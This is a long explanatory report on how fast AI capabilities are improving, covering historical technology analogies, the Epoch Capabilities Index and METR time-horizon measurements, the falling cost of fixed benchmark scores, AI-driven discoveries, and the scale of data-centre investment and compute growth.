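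David's explanation starts with the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter single-storey factories because the roof no longer had to hold heavy shafts.

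Redesigning a factory in this way made little sense while the old one still worked, so many owners waited until their buildings and engines wore out. Falling electricity prices also encouraged the change. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half the increase.

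This explains one delay well, and steam power had a similar delay. By John Kanefsky's estimates, steam supplied 21% of the power used in British mining and manufacturing in 1800, 47% in 1830 and 90% in 1870. David's argument, which concerns adoption and productivity, is a reason not to treat weak early productivity figures as proof that a technology has failed, but it can't show that any particular technology with weak figures will succeed.

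### Perez on booms and crashes

The economist Carlota Perez proposed a more general pattern in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s. They began with mechanised cotton mills, steam railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and microprocessors. In her account each one lasts roughly half a century and goes through the same sequence:

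1. A striking new technology appears and early investors make large profits.
2. Investors rush in, build far more than current demand requires and bid up share prices until they lose touch with earnings.
3. The market crashes, and a recession or political pressure brings new rules.
4. Established companies spread the technology through the rest of the economy, partly using what the boom paid for.
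5. The market becomes saturated, improvement slows and investors look for something new.

Perez's main point is that a crash can come in the middle of a technology's development, so a fall in share prices is weak evidence that the technology has reached its limit. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s fits this pattern well. Many shareholders lost money, but the lines stayed in use and the network kept growing.

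The main criticism is that five cases are very few for a theory with this many stages. Perez also chose where each revolution began and ended after she knew the outcome, which makes it easier to find a boom and a crash in the right place. Markets have crashed many times for other reasons, and some of the revolutions overlap by decades. David's argument rests on only one detailed history and an analogy. An investor in 1846 or 1929 could not have used either account to predict the date of the crash or the length of the recovery, and neither predicts a technology's annual rate of improvement.

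## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

Researchers have to measure AI's yearly rate of improvement because theories of booms and delays don't give one. They have about seven years of data, starting with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The two main long-run measures are Epoch's index and METR's time horizon, which uses tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

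The index borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's software estimates these numbers together from the benchmark results. It doesn't use release dates or compute, so the method doesn't force the index to rise steadily over time.

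The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model that scores 143 isn't "10% better" than one that scores 130. Epoch found that, at the time of the index's launch, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

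| Record-setting model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Tech Jack Solutions gives Epoch's rates as 8.2 points a year before the change and 15.5 after it. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon would double about every seven months at the earlier rate and every four months at the later one, close to METR's figures. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, because the conversion came from comparing them.

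Public models have improved at the faster pace but have not clearly exceeded it. The best score rose 12 points in the roughly ten months from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, or about 14 points a year, although Anthropic's internal index, which includes unreleased models, has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it used to, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

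Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133. Epoch also recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a score can change while the model stays the same. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by late October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166. That two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

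A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

### METR's time horizon

METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI model then tries each task six times, with tools for running code. METR fits a curve to the results:

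chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people new to the project, so someone who already knows the code may need less than two hours for a task that METR rates at two hours. The success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90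 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That was twice its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

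The range is so wide because METR ran short of hard tasks. It had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). When a model completes nearly all of them, a few successes or failures can greatly change the estimated task length at which it would fail half the time. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

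METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

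The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons as models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range came from measuring difficulty in human time.

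Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. METR accepts much of the first point. A program can score the tasks, few of them have penalties for mistakes, and none involves other people. These are good reasons not to treat "12 hours" as a description of ordinary work, but they are weaker objections to the growth rate, because every model faces the same kind of task. The rate would still mislead if AI were improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI usage data in which the length of real tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

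### Epoch's test for acceleration

A flexible curve fitted to almost any noisy series can show a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether a bend in the AI data helps predict how capable later models are.

The researchers used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. On each, a straight line means steady progress. They compared eight curves:

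1. a single straight line
2. two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
3. a line with at most one bend, placed by software
4. a line with an added logarithmic term
5. a quadratic
6. a power law
7. an exponential
8. a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Reasoning models are those that developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

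The researchers tested each curve with hindcasts, as Farmer and Lafond did, adding one observation at a time. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a burst of frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and checked whether leaving out any one observation would change which curve performed best.

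On three of the four measures, the evidence for acceleration was strong, and the two separate lines fit the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, fit a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

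The result supports a step up to a faster rate, which is a weaker claim than ever-faster progress. Nordhaus's history of computing shows similar steps. But several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test can't rule out growth that keeps speeding up. It also can't isolate the cause, because developers started using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning (training on problems whose answers a program can check) at about the same time as they introduced reasoning models. Epoch's separate estimate dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out.

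The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and a computer can often check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Training a model this way to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Progress in such work may not have sped up, and METR's results on judgment suggest that AI is at least starting from a lower level there.

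### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models from METR's data, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025.

Later models have already passed that curve. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that passes near GPT-5 would have been below that level in June, when it was at half its ceiling, so the ceiling is less than twice GPT-5's horizon, or below about four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which is more than twice the implied ceiling. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

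The S-curve had fitted the earlier data very well, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in time, while METR measured them in logarithms. A 10% error is 18 minutes for a three-hour horizon and 18 seconds for a three-minute one, so when errors are measured in time, the last few models almost entirely determine which curve fits best. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues judged it on the same data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

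Their second model is more informative because it proposes a cause. It divides a model's ability into two parts:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning, and "reasoning" is what the newer training adds. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set their sizes. Because the parts are multiplied, progress in reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve reaches its inflection point, and levels off after the last one. Burg and Ausubel describe chip density similarly, as a series of waves in which each new method extends the trend.

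The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. After its inflection point, reasoning can at most double, and base ability has little growth left. If the frontier kept doubling every four months, most of that remaining growth would happen by October 2026.

METR's older tasks were too short to test this, since the frontier was near their 16-hour limit by May. The November update is evidence against a plateau, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The ECI also kept rising over the summer, from 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 166 for GPT-6 Astra. But a few months aren't long enough to refute the second model. Ge and colleagues may also be right that another gain of this size depends on a new method as important as reasoning. They say the curve can't show whether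 such a method is coming.

### The falling price of a given score

The price of AI has fallen faster than its frontier has advanced on most scales. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% every three months. At that rate, it falls about 13-fold in a year.

On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. They counted the full cost of an answer, including any long reasoning. This matters because a new model may cost less per word but write many more words. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004. This score is adjusted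 for guessing and corresponds to answering 81.25% of the questions correctly.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 5% | 14 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 14% | 4.7 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 34% | 20 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 46% | 14 months |
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 92% | 3 months |

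The table converts yearly factors that Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives from Epoch's full study. It compares three years of AI with decades of other technologies, whose best years were faster than their averages. Even so, the fastest decade in Nordhaus's history of computing had a fall of 52% a year, far slower than AI. More seriously, the other series mostly follow the market price of one kind of product, while the AI figure follows whichever model is cheapest for a particular test. Customers don't switch models every few weeks, so they save less than the figure suggests. Developers may also train small models specifically for well-known benchmarks.

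How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends heavily on the test and on how recently a model first reached that score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. On average, they fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a high price, until competitors catch up, which would mean some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. Companies can also lower prices without improving the technology by selling at a loss to win customers.

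Estimates from earlier studies vary even more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated falls of 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, and a range of 10- to 1,000-fold for the price of generated text at fixed performance. All of these estimates show rapid falls, but the 13-fold figure is an average over one set of tests and shouldn't be treated as a constant for AI.

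If a model can do a job today for $1,000, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would bring that to about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Price trends can help a business decide when to automate such a job, but they don't help predict when AI will do a job that no model can do today at any price. Frontier scores are more relevant to that prediction, though higher spending on each answer can also raise them.

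Redwood Research checked whether higher spending explains the growth in time horizons. Under various cost limits, horizons still doubled about every three months, so models were getting better as well as more expensive to run. The analysis could understate the cost of long tasks if models succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

### How quickly benchmarks run out

Epoch's formula gives an estimate of how long a benchmark will stay useful. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. At 15.5 points a year, that takes ten months. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points, which would take more than two years.

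AI models came close to a perfect score sooner on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest group of problems in early 2026, while Fable 5 scored 88% by June. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September.

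ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and learn how to solve it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 99.9%. In the same publication, Greg Kamradt of the foundation said Astra had used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

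If models improved on ARC-AGI-3 only as fast as on the ECI, going from 1% to 99.9% in six months would imply a slope of about 1.5, roughly seven times ARC-AGI's. This estimate is rough because the scores are so close to 0% and 100%. Either a small gain in general ability produces a large gain on this test, or models improved unusually fast at the skills it requires. Neither explanation means that AI became 100 times as capable.

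The ECI also depends on tests that models have not yet exhausted. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so someone has to keep writing harder benchmarks. New tests tend to focus on what current models do badly, which can make AI look less capable than it is until developers start working on those weaknesses.

### Results outside the benchmarks

A model can lead the ECI and still do unsatisfactory work on ordinary tasks. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In November, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models, which were at the top of the ECI, and four others. None met the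 standard Epoch expects of its employees. Eleven tasks from one research group are too few to measure a trend.

Discoveries are a different kind of check, because nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem. METR (2026), in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for changes of pace around January 2026 in public records of software flaws, mathematics and algorithms. The sharpest was in software flaws:

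| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

METR could trace at least 18 of the OpenSSL flaws to AI, but only 26 of Microsoft's carried any mark of AI involvement. People may be using AI without saying so, or searching harder because they fear that attackers will. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of flaws attackers are known to have exploited was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of all recorded flaws was 45% higher. Many of the extra flaws may therefore be of little use to attackers, although attackers can also start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is disclosed.

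In August, METR reported that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but it had trouble measuring the acceleration. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but a count of papers doesn't show how much they contribute. Lists of open problems are a better guide. The mathematician Ben Green maintains a list of 100, and people solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. Between January and August 2026, three more were fully or partly solved, two of them by AI, but three is too few for a reliable trend.

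Much stronger evidence came on 6 October, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing maths problems out of about 4,000 it had tried (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). They took an average of about three hours of computation each. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count that puts 90 of the solved problems among the 500 leading open problems in mathematics.

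Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of these problems, so the results are strong evidence that AI has become more capable. They can't show whether AI will keep solving problems at this rate, because the open problems had accumulated over many years and AI probably solved the ones that suited it best first. OpenAI has not released data on which problems its model failed to solve, which makes it harder to judge how quickly AI will solve the rest.

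Algorithms showed no comparable change in August. METR examined seven records, including those of the chess program Stockfish and of contests to train small neural networks as fast as possible. Stockfish gains about 50 rating points a year from better software. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but the pace of neither clearly changed. METR finds this somewhat puzzling, since AI companies had reported using their models to speed up their own software. METR suggests that people may have spent less on using AI for these problems, that the problems may suit AI less well, or that companies may be keeping their improvements secret.

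One of those seven records changed less than eight weeks after METR's study. It is an exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows as the grids get larger. A method with an exponent of 3 needs eight times as many operations when the grids double in width, and a lower exponent means fewer. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best proven exponent by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's October results lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. The new method isn't yet faster on real computers.

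## The money, computing power and labour going into AI

In 2024, the best AI models began improving almost twice as fast, and spending on data centres rose sharply. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for most of that spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion.

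Spending is only a rough measure of effort. Some of the money buys warehouses, some only covers higher prices, and the chips it buys lose value much faster than most capital goods.

### What the investment totals include

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts spending by the same five companies at about $97 billion for 2020, more than $400 billion for 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more for 2026. Different accounting years probably explain part of the gap between the two sets of figures. Wachter and Wachter's 2025 total uses Microsoft's year to June and Oracle's year to May, so it misses months in which spending was rising fast. The forecasts have also kept going up. The five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

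These totals cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's delivery warehouses. If their non-AI spending has stayed near $155 billion, their total for 2022, about $600 billion of the $755 billion is for AI. This estimate is rough because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI.

The totals also leave out other builders. Wachter and Wachter count another $38 billion in 2025 from Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller companies that rent out AI chips. But adding the computing bills of OpenAI or Anthropic would lead to double counting, since these companies mostly rent chips that someone else has already counted as investment.

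Goldman Sachs puts global AI investment at about $1.02 trillion for 2026, including $581 billion in the US. Computing power is more concentrated in the US. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. Investment and computing power can be in different countries. For example, a new memory factory in South Korea is Korean investment even if its chips go to Virginia.

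Economists who want a figure for the United States alone use the national accounts, which don't have a category for AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, adds up spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment and gets about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but this includes ordinary office computers. To isolate AI, he extends the 2015–2022 trend in this spending and counts only the amount above it, about 1.3% of GDP. Epoch AI uses a similar method for computers, and warns that the estimate will be wrong if companies are also buying more or fewer computers for other reasons.

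Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, start instead from spending on data centre buildings. Their paper, *Financing the AI boom*, assumes that the equipment inside costs three times as much as the building. Denar.mk's *Вештачката интелигенција ја држи американската економија, но таа е нејзината најголема ранливост* puts construction spending in June 2026 at $68.3 billion a year, which would make the total about $270 billion. That is well below Furman's above-trend figure, perhaps because companies are putting more expensive chips in each building than the paper assumes.

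| Measure | What it covers | Yearly amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, worldwide | AI investment by all companies | $1.02 trillion |
| Five hyperscalers | All their capital expenditure, worldwide | $755 billion to over $800 billion |
| Furman, total | US data centres and all computer and communications equipment | $840 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, US | AI investment by all companies | $581 billion |
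| Furman, above trend | The part of his total that exceeds the old trend | about $440 billion |
| Building costs times four | US data centres and their equipment | about $270 billion |

### Investment and economic growth

Investment on this scale can seem to account for nearly all economic growth. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, October 2025) reported Furman's calculation that, excluding data centres and information processing technology, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

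That calculation removed the investment but not the imports that came with it. GDP measures what a country produces, so a $100 server imported from Taiwan has no net effect on it, adding $100 to investment and subtracting $100 through imports. Furman (2026) assumes that American companies import 75% of the extra equipment and buildings. On that assumption, extra spending equal to 1.3% of GDP directly adds only about 0.3% to GDP.

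Furman also ran the spending through the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, which accounts for effects on interest rates and jobs, and again got about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households feel richer and spend more, raised the figure to about 0.6%. The simulation leaves out productivity gains from using AI. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* adds that official statistics probably miss part of what the five companies invest.

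The gross figure is the better guide to the pace of AI progress, because imported chips train models as well as domestic ones do. A small effect on GDP therefore does not show that the effort is small.

### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centres by the electric power they can draw. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a typical campus for training AI at 200 megawatts, which uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes:

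| Part of the campus | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $5.6 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | $2.2 billion |
| Grid connection and other power equipment | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion |

Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power. The rest runs about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, each with 72 chips, or 84,000 chips in total. The whole campus costs nearly $100,000 per chip. Five such campuses would draw a gigawatt and cost $41 billion, so $600 billion would pay for about 15 gigawatts.

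By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in early 2026 that all the AI chips it tracks would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, excluding the extra power used by servers and buildings. A year of spending at the 2026 rate would therefore roughly double the world's existing capacity. Much of the new capacity will come into use later, because companies pay for land, buildings and grid connections well before they switch on the chips.

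### How fast computing power is growing

Chips differ greatly in power, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2023. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Assuming installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of these were in operation.

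The growth rate of AI computing power depends on whether one counts only newly sold chips or all chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put growth in the total at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are consistent because the rapid growth in sales in 2023 made the total grow faster for a while. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total would slow to the same rate, because the past year's sales would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold.

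Growth in the total has already slowed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, grew much faster.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 2023 | about 6-fold |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5-fold |
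| Total computing power | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold |
| Total computing power | year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to run agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023 to 2025 | about 4-fold |

An agent may have to keep hundreds of pages of text in memory while it produces a few more lines. The speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips then matters more than how many calculations it can do. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Li's work, one GB300 can do as much on this kind of task as eight H200s, which are slightly improved H100s. When Epoch checked this calculated capacity with an actual model, the GB300 produced about half the calculated output. Epoch expects the growth to slow, because the next generation of Nvidia chips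 should bring a gain of about 2.2 times instead of eight.

Computing power is growing because of both higher spending and better chips. Hyperscalers' spending rose about 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold growth, close to the measured figure. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about two-thirds of that growth. If spending stopped growing, growth in newly sold computing power would fall to about 30% a year.

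### What AI companies do with their share

Most of this computing power doesn't go to the companies at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or is used to select the posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates, Meta used about half its chips to select posts and advertisements in mid-2025. The hyperscalers' investment therefore overstates the effort going into advancing the frontier.

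It may also understate how fast that effort is growing. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, its computing power grew faster, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, or 17-fold in two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

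AI companies divide their compute between research, training and serving customers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues describe research as many small training runs that test new methods. Developers then use the successful methods together in one large run, which can use tens of thousands of linked chips.

A rough calculation suggests that the final training run can be a small part of a developer's computing bill. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew steadily, it had the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s on average that year, which works out at about $2 an hour for each. Running 50,000 of them for 100 days would cost about $240 million, or 1.5% of the year's bill. Even several runs of that size would leave most of the money for experiments and serving customers,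 so the cost of training one model is a poor measure of what a developer spends on progress.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that compute makes up most of AI companies' expenses, so staff must account for less than half. Pay for the best-known researchers has nevertheless risen to very high levels. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

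Bloom and colleagues' correction for wages would therefore be unusually large for AI. The number of experienced researchers can't grow 17-fold in two years, as OpenAI's computing power did, so the growth of total research effort depends on how well extra chips can make up for a shortage of people.

### Comparison with earlier investment booms

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. Building them would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He estimated 2.8% in his March draft, using the same cost per gigawatt. His September estimate is higher mainly because it includes early spending on projects that companies will finish after 2032.

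The March draft also gives averages for earlier American booms. These are the right figures to compare with his projection, but people often quote peak years instead. Roberts, for example, says in *AI and the railway mania* that railway investment eventually reached 6% of GDP. A Columbia Business School article on Van Nieuwerburgh's work makes the opposite mistake, describing AI's 2.8% average as larger than the railway boom at its peak.

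| Boom in the US | Average share of GDP | Highest share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–90 | 2.4% | about 6% |
| Electrification, 1905–25 | 1.1% | – |
| Interstate highways, 1956–73 | 1.6% | – |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | about 1.5% |
| AI, 2025 to September 2026, actual | about 1.7% | 2.3% |
| AI, 2025–32, projected | 3.6% | – |

The telecoms peak comes from Wachter and Wachter, and the actual AI figures from Understanding AI. The latter divide the five companies' worldwide spending by American GDP, so they include some buildings in other countries and leave out other companies' projects in the US.

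So far, AI investment has clearly passed that of the telecoms boom but not that of the railways, by either average or peak. To reach Van Nieuwerburgh's average, it would have to run at more than 4% of GDP from 2027 to 2032. He also ranks the projected buildout above the American canal boom.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, often cited as the standard for an all-out effort, were much smaller. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that each cost about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. They also differ from the AI boom in that governments funded them to reach a single goal and didn't need them to make a profit.

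Other comparisons measure how much investment rises during a boom rather than its level. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the rise in AI investment was "not particularly large by historical standards". The rise was about 1% of GDP, which matched the American shale oil boom of the 2010s and was half the rise in spending on information technology in the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

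Their data ended in 2025. According to The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*, by July 2026 another BIS economist, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, had written that AI investment was on track to outgrow every earlier technology boom in his study only three years after it began. He compared it with technology booms such as canals, railways and the internet, but not with the Japanese and Australian cases.

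### How long the chips stay useful

A maintained railway line can carry trains for a century, but AI chips become outdated within years because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. In late 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much calculation as a dollar spent on an H100 or H200, according to figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that each generation of Nvidia chips has tended to fall below half of the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips about four years after its introduction.

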